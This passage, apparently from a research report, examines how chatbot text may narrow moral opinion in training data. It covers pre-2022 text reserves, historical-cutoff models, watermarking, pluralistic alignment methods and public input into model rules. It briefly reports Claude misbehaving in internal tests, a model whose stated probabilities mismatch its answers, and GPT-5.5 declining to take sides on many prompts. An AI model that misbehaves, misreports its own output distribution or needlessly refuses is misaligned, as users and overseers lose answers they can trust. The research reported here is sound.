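Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, within a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032, a forecast cited in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). The central estimate is about twelve times the size of the Beam corpus. The reserve of pre-chatbot text must be smaller than the stock, because the stock includes text written after ChatGPT's release and pages that nobody archived in time.

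The collections researchers have actually assembled are much smaller. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of roughly 600 billion tokens, one-fortieth the size of Beam's corpus. It includes scientific papers, Reddit threads, Wikipedia, web pages and self-published fiction, limited to text from December 2022 or earlier wherever the sources allowed it.

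Nobody seems to have measured how much of this text expresses moral opinion. If 1% of Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens did, that would be 7.5 billion posts of 400 tokens, far more than anyone needs to preserve the main positions on filial duty. Small languages and earlier periods have much less text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. The same 1% share would equal about 100,000 posts of 300 words, which would have to cover every moral question that Poles wrote about in the whole period. A view held in one region might appear only a few times or not at all.

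### Whose opinions it records

Most people in the past left no published writing. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, note that historical collections over-represent literate people with links to institutions and contain much less everyday speech. Some texts were lost, and others survive only on paper. On a daughter's duty, a nineteenth-century collection would probably contain more writing by clergymen and judges than by daughters nursing a parent. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, adds that a model of texts may not also model the minds that produced them.

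The language of an archive can limit which social classes it represents. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. Only an educated minority could write that language, so even a complete archive of it would leave out most people in China.

Copyright affects which periods are available. The makers of talkie, a model trained on old English text, stopped at the end of 1930 because American works up to then are in the public domain. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) estimate in *Introducing talkie* that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before that date. A freely usable reserve would probably have far fewer books from the following six decades, when many colonies became independent and the American civil rights movement took place. The web then let many more people publish, but as the survey of Reddit users showed, those who wrote the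 most were far from typical.

Text from before chatbots also preserves old prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes two small models trained on its Polish corpus and prompted with a phrase from the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". One model produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a demographic report and invented contradictory numbers. Given a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the second model wrote an ordinary birth notice. The prompt therefore affected the output, but the prejudice came from the corpus. Because the corpus is in Polish, it also leaves out whatever Galicia's Jews wrote in Yiddish, and so contains little of their reply to such accusations.

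The makers decided not to suppress such output, because historians need an accurate picture of the period's writing. A chatbot developer would probably filter it, which is reasonable, but filtering would apply today's moral standards, so the reserve would no longer be an independent record of earlier ones.

### The cost of stopping in 2022

A model trained only on the reserve of text from before chatbots would avoid their influence, but it would also miss everything people had learned since. Developers who trained a model this way would be deliberately choosing the "value-lock" that Bender and colleagues warned about.

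Whether it is worth choosing pre-chatbot text over recent writing depends on how fast opinion changes. Suppose people's views on what Marta owes her father move by 0.05 points a year on the ten-point scale, and chatbots have pushed recent writing 0.3 points away from those views. A reserve of text that ends in late 2022 would be the better guide to current opinion for six years, until it too was 0.3 points off. If people's views moved by 0.15 points a year, it would be the better guide for only two years.

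Developers could mix the reserve with newer text. Xie and Hu recommend keeping a permanent core of human data and using it in every round of training. They also suggest limits on the synthetic share: 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. They give no figure for moral advice, which could belong in either of the last two groups. These limits are rough guides, since Kovač and colleagues found that the same synthetic share damaged some kinds of writing much more than others.

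A permanent core limits drift by pulling models back towards the opinions of its own date, but this also holds them back when people change their opinions for good reasons. In the earlier calculation of drift, people's average was 5, and the text's average settled at 3.2 when a tenth of the posts were fresh human text. Suppose people later had good reasons to ask more of Marta and their average rose to 7. With fresh human posts, the text's average would rise to 5.2. If the human tenth came from a 2022 reserve instead, it would stay at 3.2.

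### Models that stop at an earlier date

Several groups have trained language models only on historical text. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B on 80 billion tokens, in versions with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which is nearly twice as large. Talkie is larger still and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1930 is a poor substitute because it doesn't reliably keep information about later events out of the answers.

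Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough to support them. Each model completed every sentence 25 times with a judgment and a reason. The models gave opposite judgments on 10 of the 12 sentences. In talkie's completions, the death penalty for murder was justifiable because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime, and marriage between people of different races was unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony".

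The count of 10 overstates how far the models differ on moral questions in general, because the researchers wanted contested issues and drew four of the questions from a list of those on which American opinion had changed most.

It is also unclear how well talkie represents its own period. On the eight questions that could be checked, the side it took matched the majority in the oldest available poll five times, while random guessing would match four times on average. The polls are a weak test because they all date from 1936 or later, some from the 1960s. Yakura and colleagues treat the result as evidence about the model's voice, not about what people believed in 1930.

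Talkie's answers varied more than GPT-5.5's. Talkie's completions were mixed on euthanasia and on hitting children who misbehave. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, and when the researchers made it choose, it tended to settle on a single word for each question. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers, but the two models differ in so many ways that the cutoff date can't be singled out as the cause.

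Date-limited models may also help people see their own views as belonging to a period. In the main experiment, 240 British and American adults tried to predict the judgments of either talkie or GPT-5.5 and talked with that model. Beforehand, both groups thought that people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. On a seven-point scale, participants' rating of the past fell from 5.49 to 4.66 after they talked with talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 after they talked with GPT-5.5. Talkie didn't make people reconsider their own values noticeably more than GPT-5.5 did, though one participant wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

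### Using them as a baseline

To get a baseline that differs from talkie in as few ways as possible, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but trained it on recent web pages. Comparing talkie's moral answers with the twin's would be fairer than comparing them with GPT-5.5's, but the two models' training texts also differ in quality, because talkie learned from scanned pages full of misread letters. In the team's tests, models trained on raw scans learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

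Keeping later knowledge out of a historical corpus is difficult. Talkie's makers filtered its corpus for anachronisms, but the model's output still includes facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in because old books often have modern introductions and catalogues contain wrong dates.

Post-training added more modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference books, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists. A model meant to represent 1930 had therefore learned some of its style, and perhaps some of its moral judgments, from a 2026 chatbot. The version from before post-training is the safer baseline. TypewriterLM avoided this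 problem because its example answers came directly from historical documents.

None of these models can be used to measure the effect of chatbots on moral writing, because nearly a century of other changes separates 1930 from 2026. Researchers would need two otherwise identical models, one trained on text up to 2022 and the other up to 2026. They would also need matching models with earlier cutoffs, say 2014 and 2018, to see how fast the moral content of web text was already changing. If the average answer to Marta's question moved by 0.2 points in each of the earlier four-year periods and by 0.6 in the latest, chatbots would be one possible cause of the extra 0.4, but a pandemic or a new law on care could be another.

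### Identifying human text from after 2022

The simplest evidence that a text predates chatbots is an independent dated copy. If Common Crawl saved a page in 2021, the text existed in 2021. The date printed on the page is much weaker evidence because anyone can change it, as Burden and colleagues warn. Archives should also keep every version. Pant gives the example of a newspaper that reports 300 people at a council hearing and corrects the figure to 30 the next day. An archive that kept only the latest version would lose the mistake, and could also lose the record of an editor changing position on a moral issue. For text first saved after 2022, a dated copy shows when it appeared but not who or what wrote it.

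Watermarks try to mark the machine text instead, so that developers can filter it out. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two random halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count how many of a text's $n$ tokens come from the favoured halves. If the count is $g$, the evidence for a watermark is

$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}.$$

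Suppose a watermarked model picks favoured tokens 60% of the time. A 400-token post would then contain about 240 of them, giving a $z$-score of 4, and fewer than one in 20,000 human posts of that length would score as high. A 50-token reply would contain about 30, and one in ten human replies of that length would have at least as many. If someone replaced half the words of the long post with their own, its count would fall to about 220, which one in forty human posts would reach. A filter that relies on watermarks would also classify text as human if it came from a model whose developer doesn't use them.

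The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to mark generated text in a form that software can detect, except when their tools only assist with standard editing. Organisations must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper could therefore print an AI-written advice column without a label if an editor had checked it. Marta's post wouldn't need disclosure either, because the duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. Burden and colleagues consider the marking rule a step in the right direction, but note that the Act's data-quality duties fall on AI developers and not on those who supply the data.

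China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further. They require visible labels on generated text and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and flag posts that seem to be AI-generated, and people must declare generated text when they post it. But a user can ask a developer for text without the visible label, and the hidden label disappears when someone copies a paragraph into a new post. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) expects many systems and users to omit or ignore such labels. Even if everyone obeyed the rules, an unlabelled page could be AI-generated text from a country with no such rules.

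Human writers can instead vouch for their own work. Under a standard called C2PA, a publisher can attach a signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited, and software can detect later tampering. A signed record can still be false or incomplete, because a publisher can leave steps out, and Marta could sign a paragraph that a chatbot wrote.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began certifying books as "Human Authored" in January 2025. Authors sign an agreement that they wrote the text themselves, and nobody checks the prose with a detector. The agreement allows them to use AI for spelling, research and brainstorming. An author could honestly sign it after asking a chatbot what grown children owe their parents and writing a book defending its answer.

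## Making models give more varied moral answers

Archives, watermarks and certificates help developers separate human text from AI text. Another proposal is to make the AI text more varied. Some of what chatbots write becomes training data, so more varied moral answers today may give later models a wider range of views to learn from. Output is pluralistic if it represents several reasonable views instead of one.

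### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. They are easiest to compare on a single question, such as whether assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a patient who has asked to die, should be legal. Suppose 60% of a country's people would allow it for the terminally ill, 30% would keep it illegal, and 10% would allow it for any adult who has made a settled decision.

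An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, so its reply would set out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it.

A steerable model faithfully adopts a view when asked to. For example, a hospital chaplain who opposes assisted dying could ask for the case against it and get an argument that other opponents would recognise as their own.

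A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, with each reply taking one position. If 60% of the population gives one answer, 30% a second and 10% a third, then of 100 people who ask the model, about 60 get the first answer, 30 the second and 10 the third.

The three kinds would have different effects on the next model's training text. If people posted the replies whole, an Overton model would give each position about a third of the space, including the one that only 10% of people hold. A distributional model would preserve the 60/30/10 split. A steerable model would reproduce whatever mixture its users asked for, which could be very one-sided if supporters of one position used chatbots more.

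Post-training narrows the range of a model's replies. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of this apparent loss of variety to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful content, and to longer replies that combine what the original model would have spread over several. The paper studied open-ended questions in general, but on moral dilemmas, Russo and colleagues found that models gave a narrower range of reasons than people did.

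### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The method that takes the fewest resources needs no training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of the same name, in which the prompt asks the model for several answers, usually five, and a probability for each. The user can read them all, or a program can pick one at random according to the probabilities.

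Zhang and colleagues argue that when a post-trained model is asked for one answer, it tends to give the most typical one, partly because human raters prefer familiar text even when the answers are equally correct. If the prompt asks for a set of answers with probabilities, the most typical response is a set that resembles the range of answers in the pretraining text. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed American states this way, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large web corpus.

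On moral questions, the method therefore recovers the balance of opinion in the text rather than among people. If opponents of assisted dying are 30% of people and each writes twice as much as everyone else, a 60/30/10 split among people becomes 46/46/8 in the text.

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in poems, stories and jokes as asking for one answer at a time. One post-trained model kept 24% of its original variety in poems when asked directly and 67% with verbalized sampling. But much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. When people rated the variety of jokes on a four-point scale, the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling, which asks for a list with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

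Later tests of verbalized sampling were less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better when asked for probabilities. In *Creative Priming* (2026), verbalized sampling increased variety but lowered the judged quality of GPT-5.4's responses from 89.7 to 85.2.

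A model's answers also may not follow the probabilities it states. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the distribution it was supposed to match. A chatbot could therefore report the 60/30/10 split correctly and still give nearly everyone the majority's answer. Leaving the random choice to an ordinary program avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues did this when simulating people being persuaded to give to charity. The model proposed five replies at each turn, and in one version a program drew one according to the stated probabilities. The simulated donations were closer to real people's than those from direct prompting.

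### Training a model to match people's answers

Developers can also train a model to reproduce a spread of answers. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, many of them records of how different people answered the same questions. Each training example describes a task and then lists several answers in random order. The model is trained only to predict the answers. A fifth of the examples omit the description, so the model has to infer the task from the answers already shown.

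This encourages variety because no single prediction is right every time. If the answers about assisted dying split 60/30/10, a model that predicts those proportions has an average penalty of

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90.$$

A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 98% and the others 1% each has a penalty of 1.85.

The researchers then tested three families of models on seven data sets left out of training. They measured the difference between a model's probabilities and the real distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. On survey questions from many countries, a Gemma model scored 0.077 after spectrum tuning, 0.094 after pretraining alone and 0.270 after ordinary post-training. A model that always gave the majority answer on assisted dying would score 0.16 or 0.24, depending on the base of the logarithm. In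 all 21 comparisons, spectrum tuning came closer to the real distribution than ordinary post-training. It did better than pretraining alone in 10, about the same in 10 and worse in one.

Spectrum tuning may also help with steerability, a model's ability to adapt to new examples such as one person's earlier answers. Ordinary post-training made models less accurate in 35 of 76 tests of this ability. Spectrum-tuned models usually adapted about as well as pretrained ones, but they did worse than ordinary chatbots on general ability tests and often ignored instructions about length. Sorensen and colleagues think developers may need separate models for giving the single best reply and for representing a range of answers.

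Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which controls the range of views a model expresses while keeping ordinary post-training. The developer decides how often each view should appear. Another model labels the view each answer expresses, and training rewards good answers while keeping the mix of views close to the target. For example, if ordinary training would produce a 95/4/1 split among three views on assisted dying and the target is 60/30/10, the ideal solution for matching the target exactly multiplies the probability of every answer expressing the first view by 60/95, the second by 30/4 and the third by 10. Within each view, better answers are favoured as strongly as before. In experiments, the method improved reward on one value while moving the model's answers on another closer to the target.

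Any such target represents a particular population at a particular time. Suppose people's opinions on assisted dying later moved to 40/50/10, while models kept to the old split and wrote half of all posts. The posts would then split 50/40/10. Anyone who judged public opinion by them would think the old majority view was still the most common, and a developer who used them to set the next target would help to entrench that view.

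### Variety across models

The methods so far draw several views from one model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) instead combines a large general model with smaller ones, each trained on writing from a particular community. For a question about assisted dying, a model trained on religious writing and another trained on writing by disability campaigners could each generate a comment. The general model could combine the comments into an Overton-style reply, base its reply on one of them on request, or weight them to match the spread of views in a population.

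The community models learn their views from a community's own writing, so they should depend less on the general model's stereotypes. But it is hard to collect enough text for many communities, and people often belong to more than one. The final summary may also lose what made a view distinctive, since Johnson and colleagues found summaries that reversed a text's values. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several views itself, which removes the need for a separate summary but means that all the views in a reply come from the same model.

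Variety could also come from companies offering different models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West tested this over repeated rounds of training. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share and wrote continuations of passages from it. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally again and trained the models on them, for ten rounds in all. They measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

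A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but four models did best on average over ten. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text, but it improved over time. When the models were nearly three times as large, 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with original text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed which number of models did best.

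Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text resembling what it would have written anyway, but can learn from another model's text. With more models, each one also trained on less synthetic text, which could have slowed the decline by itself. They concluded from separate tests that the amount of text didn't fully explain the result. Adding more models of the same kind didn't prevent the decline, but combining two model families worked better than using two models from one family.

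The ideal number of models in this experiment is weak evidence of how many chatbot companies the world needs. The large commercial models train on overlapping text, and several studies have found that they give similar answers. People also use some of these models far more than others, which lowers the effective number. In addition, models can get better at predicting Wikipedia without preserving moral views.

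### How many views a reply represents

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find their own views in chatbots' replies. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other subjects. For three of the questions, each participant wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' replies represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. Software used the votes to group people with similar views. A reply counted as covering a view if the people who held that view rated the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

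A model's score is the average share of views that its replies cover. A reply about assisted dying in which only the 60% group felt represented would score 1/3, or 0.6 if each view counted in proportion to its supporters. The eight models, all now old, averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. Together they scored 0.69, counting a view as covered if at least one model's reply represented it. Comparing chatbots would therefore help, but would still leave out nearly a third of the views. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a reply that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may still disagree about whether a reply represents it, which makes large groups harder to satisfy.

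The score rewards a reply for every view it adds, even if the reply becomes too long to read. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to this and measure approval instead. They had 7,434 Americans rate replies to questions on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Some replies were balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these replies differed by less than 5% on average. Approval of balanced replies was less than 10% lower than approval of replies that took the participant's own side.

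This is encouraging, since Röttger and colleagues found that writers often prefer a model's text even when it exaggerates their views. But participants in Stray and colleagues' study judged replies as readers. Someone asking for a letter to a newspaper about assisted dying will probably have less use for a paragraph defending the other side.

People who want help with such a letter also tend to tell the chatbot what they think. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views when given the user's belief. So Overton pluralism may be weakest in the conversations most likely to produce a published opinion.

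### What people do with a varied answer

Even if a reply contains every view, people choose what to post. Suppose everyone in the country reads a reply with all three positions on assisted dying. Half of them post the view they already held, and the other half post the paragraph they find best written, which happens to defend the majority position. The posts then split 80/15/5, and the effective number of views falls from 2.45 to 1.85. The people who posted may still understand the objections better than before, which a count of posts wouldn't show.

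Bhatia and colleagues found that models trained on mostly neutral answers became more neutral. If people post whole AI replies that give even-handed summaries of moral positions, a later model trained on many of them may learn to list three positions on every question. Arguments by people who hold those positions would also make up less of its training text.

Variety from one model also doesn't replace independent human testimony. A distributional model might write 30 posts against assisted dying, some in the voice of hospice nurses. These posts could preserve arguments that real nurses made years ago. But no nurse has reported anything new, so if patients have started to talk more about being a burden since the law changed, readers can't learn that from the posts. Readers who count them as 30 separate opinions are double-counting, like the participants in Qiu and colleagues' theory.

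Some of the variety may not reflect a view anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that varied wording or a high entropy score can't establish that a model covers views people support. The survey recommends that benchmarks also record who judged which views were reasonable. For Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, the judges were all in the United States.

### False balance

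Presenting several views in every reply can make an indefensible view look respectable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their roadmap. Under their definition, an answer can count as reasonable because many people agree with it, whatever the evidence. If a tenth of a country thought doctors should end the lives of severely disabled people without asking them, a model might present that view alongside the three positions on assisted dying. A distributional model would be worse in one respect, because it would give some users only that answer.

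One suggested remedy is for models to state how much support or certainty each answer has, though they reportedly struggle to do this. The figures could also be lost when someone copies a single paragraph into a post. Support is also a poor measure of moral merit, since slavery once had wide support.

Stray and colleagues limit balance to disputes about values, so a model would give both sides on carbon taxes but not on whether the climate is changing. This rules out many cases where balance would mislead, but moral disputes often include factual ones. For example, opponents of assisted dying may say that legalising it leads to pressure on disabled patients. A model should report the evidence on that claim even if it makes one side look weaker. The evidence can't settle how much weight to give a patient's freedom, which is a question of values.

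A developer could exclude views with less than 5% support, but that rule would also have excluded many moral reforms in their early years. It could instead exclude only cruel views, but then someone, usually the company, has to decide which views are cruel. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may impose further limits, such as safety rules. A pluralistic model therefore still reflects its developer's opinion about which views deserve a hearing. That opinion may be easier to challenge if the developer publishes the list of excluded views and its reasons.

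### Training the next model on varied answers

No published experiment seems to have trained later models on pluralistic moral text and measured the effect on their views. In the closest test of verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition math problems under several prompting methods. They then had another model solve the problems and trained three smaller models on the results.

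| Training problems | Average accuracy on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| none | 32.8% |
| written one at a time | 30.6% |
| written in lists of five | 34.3% |
| written in lists of five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| same, over several turns of conversation | 37.5% |

Varied synthetic text produced better models than repetitive synthetic text, which made models worse on average. But the study covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last or grow over more rounds. It also used mathematics, where answers can be checked, so the researchers could tell that the added variety was useful. A wider range of moral answers could include lost human views, invented views or noise, and test accuracy wouldn't show which.

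An experiment on moral views could start by training a model on 1,000 human posts about assisted dying, split 60/30/10 among three views. The model would answer new users either in its usual way or in one of the three pluralistic ways. The users would decide what to post and edit it as they liked, and the next model would train on their posts. After five generations, the researchers would compare each group's split with the original and ask people who hold the 10% view whether they still recognised their view in the posts. To see how much the users' choices mattered, the researchers could repeat the experiment with every reply posted unedited.

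## Collecting new moral judgements from people

Only people can supply the moral views they have formed since a chatbot was trained; the chatbot can't report them, even if it gives varied answers. As the drift calculation showed, a steady share of fresh human data (text or judgements that people produce without a model) also limits how far a retraining loop can move opinion. Most projects that collect such data ask people for rules or ratings, which take less effort than essays. The rules and ratings influence post-training but don't change the pretraining text.

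### Rules from the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to propose rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 American adults suggested 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderation left 275 statements. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with it:

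$$P(\text{agree}\mid\text{group A})\times P(\text{agree}\mid\text{group B}).$$

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement that was equally popular in both groups therefore needed about 85% support in each. They reworded the statements as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", and a model used these to revise and judge answers during post-training.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers the objection, because a minority can block a rule, but only if it is large enough to form its own group. Suppose 70% of voters belong to a group in which 95% want chatbots to stress family duty, and the rest belong to a group in which 40% do. More than 78% of voters support the rule, but it scores only 0.38. The opposite rule would score 0.03. The constitution would contain neither rule,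 and the model would answer Marta according to its other training.

Huang and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained the same way but with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and performed about as well on language and mathematics. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often gave no opinion. The public had asked for impartiality, and impartial answers don't reflect the range of the public's views.

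*Collective alignment* (2025) describes an OpenAI exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The model had already been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the rules. Researchers and models drafted changes where people disagreed with the rules, and OpenAI adopted some after internal review. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with participants, and its report doesn't measure how the changes affected later models. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it is still investing in such exercises.

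*Apertus* (2025) describes an 11-article charter that the model's Swiss developers wrote themselves before asking 163 Swiss residents whether they agreed with it. During post-training, a model uses the charter to judge answers. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One discussion, about mentors who act as an external conscience, led to a tool that reminds Claude of its ethical commitments during a task. With the tool, Claude misbehaved much less often in several internal tests, though pausing to reflect may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic hopes the discussions will also inform Claude's constitution.

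All these exercises look for agreement or leave the developer to resolve disagreements. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a Danish proposal, would record disagreements instead. A deliberative body would mark each rule as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested rule would have a main version and at least one minority version with equal standing, and the same body would draft both so that the minority's wording wasn't worse. A later review could make a minority version the main one. To qualify, a disagreement would have to concern values, survive informed discussion and belong to a recognisable group, which would exclude a lone reformer.

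The researchers tested the process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the deliberative body acted in good faith. No one has yet trained a model on such a document.

### Ratings of model answers

Ratings can capture disagreements that a list of shared rules leaves out. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models: two about their values, two about something controversial where they live and two about anything. Participants rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers linked the ratings to each person's background. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

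The PRISM dataset's effect depends on how developers use it. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used it to imitate a citizens' assembly. They drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery, with quotas based on American adults' age, gender, religion and four other characteristics, and trained small Llama models on the panel's preferences. They tested the models against a constitution from Huang and colleagues' public exercise. Models trained on the panel's preferences ranked above those trained on all raters' preferences under all six ranking methods.

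Another version kept all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being drawn. It also did better than equal weighting, though not as well as the panel. But matching demographics doesn't guarantee matching moral opinions. The quotas applied to each characteristic separately, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and of older people but too few older women. Raters from other countries could also fill the American quotas.

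A bigger problem is that people can only choose among the answers a model offers. If all four answers tell Marta to put her own life first, a rater who thinks she should move in with her father can only pick the gentlest one. To measure this problem, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among answers that deliberately expressed different values. They then compared the choices with what 21 models wrote for the same prompts. In English, the models so consistently favoured secular values and self-expression that they covered only 41% of people's preferences.

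When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, compared with 60% when the prompt asked for four answers representing diverse values. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn a chosen set of values from each kind of data, using another model in place of the human rater. Models fine-tuned on the independently written answers did little better than chance against their original versions, while those fine-tuned on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Varied answers from one model also worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models.

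The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinions divide on the same question. Participants also explained 44% of their choices. These explanations may be the most useful part of the dataset for preserving moral opinion, because participants can give reasons that none of the four answers contains.

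### When participants use chatbots

People who take part in these projects may ask a chatbot what to write. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and an AI-text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, found a rate of about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

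Both studies are from 2023 and concern writing, so they are a poor guide to how many people now use AI to rate answers. Ranking four answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so people may be less tempted to use AI for it, but AI-text detectors can't be used on a ranking. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from submitting AI-written responses. The Community Alignment team trained its raters, tested their attention and had people check the written explanations. An attention test will catch careless raters, but it may miss someone who pastes each question into a chatbot that can pass the test.

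Supervised sessions without phones would prevent most direct use of chatbots but cost more. They can't remove opinions that people had already absorbed from chatbots. In late 2023, 84% of PRISM's participants had already used language models, directly or through other products. Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without the screening had produced poor data. The screening probably improved the proposed rules, but it also excluded the people chatbots were least likely to have influenced.

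Researchers can still recruit people with little exposure to chatbots. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that about 6% used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. These heavy users were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated. A project that recruited only light users would therefore underrepresent these groups, and any difference between the moral opinions of light and heavy users could come from age or education. It would be safer to recruit both and record how much each person uses AI.

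### Training that allows for influence

Standard preference training has no place for such a record. It usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose people would divide evenly over whether Marta should put her own life first, but after a year of chatbot advice 60% prefer the answer that she should. The formula gives that answer a reward advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training then makes the answer more common, and the next group of raters will have seen more of it. The double-counting that Qiu and colleagues describe can enter preference training in this way.

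A developer could add a term $bx$ to the reward difference, where $x$ records whether the rater has seen the chatbot's advice and $b$ measures the advice's effect. To estimate $b$, the developer would need people assigned at random to avoid the advice. If those people still divided evenly between the two answers, $b$ would be 0.41 and neither answer would receive extra reward. But some of the advice may have taught people true things, such as how well patients do in care homes. The correction would then remove what people had learned along with any undue influence, so someone would still have to judge which changes of mind to respect.

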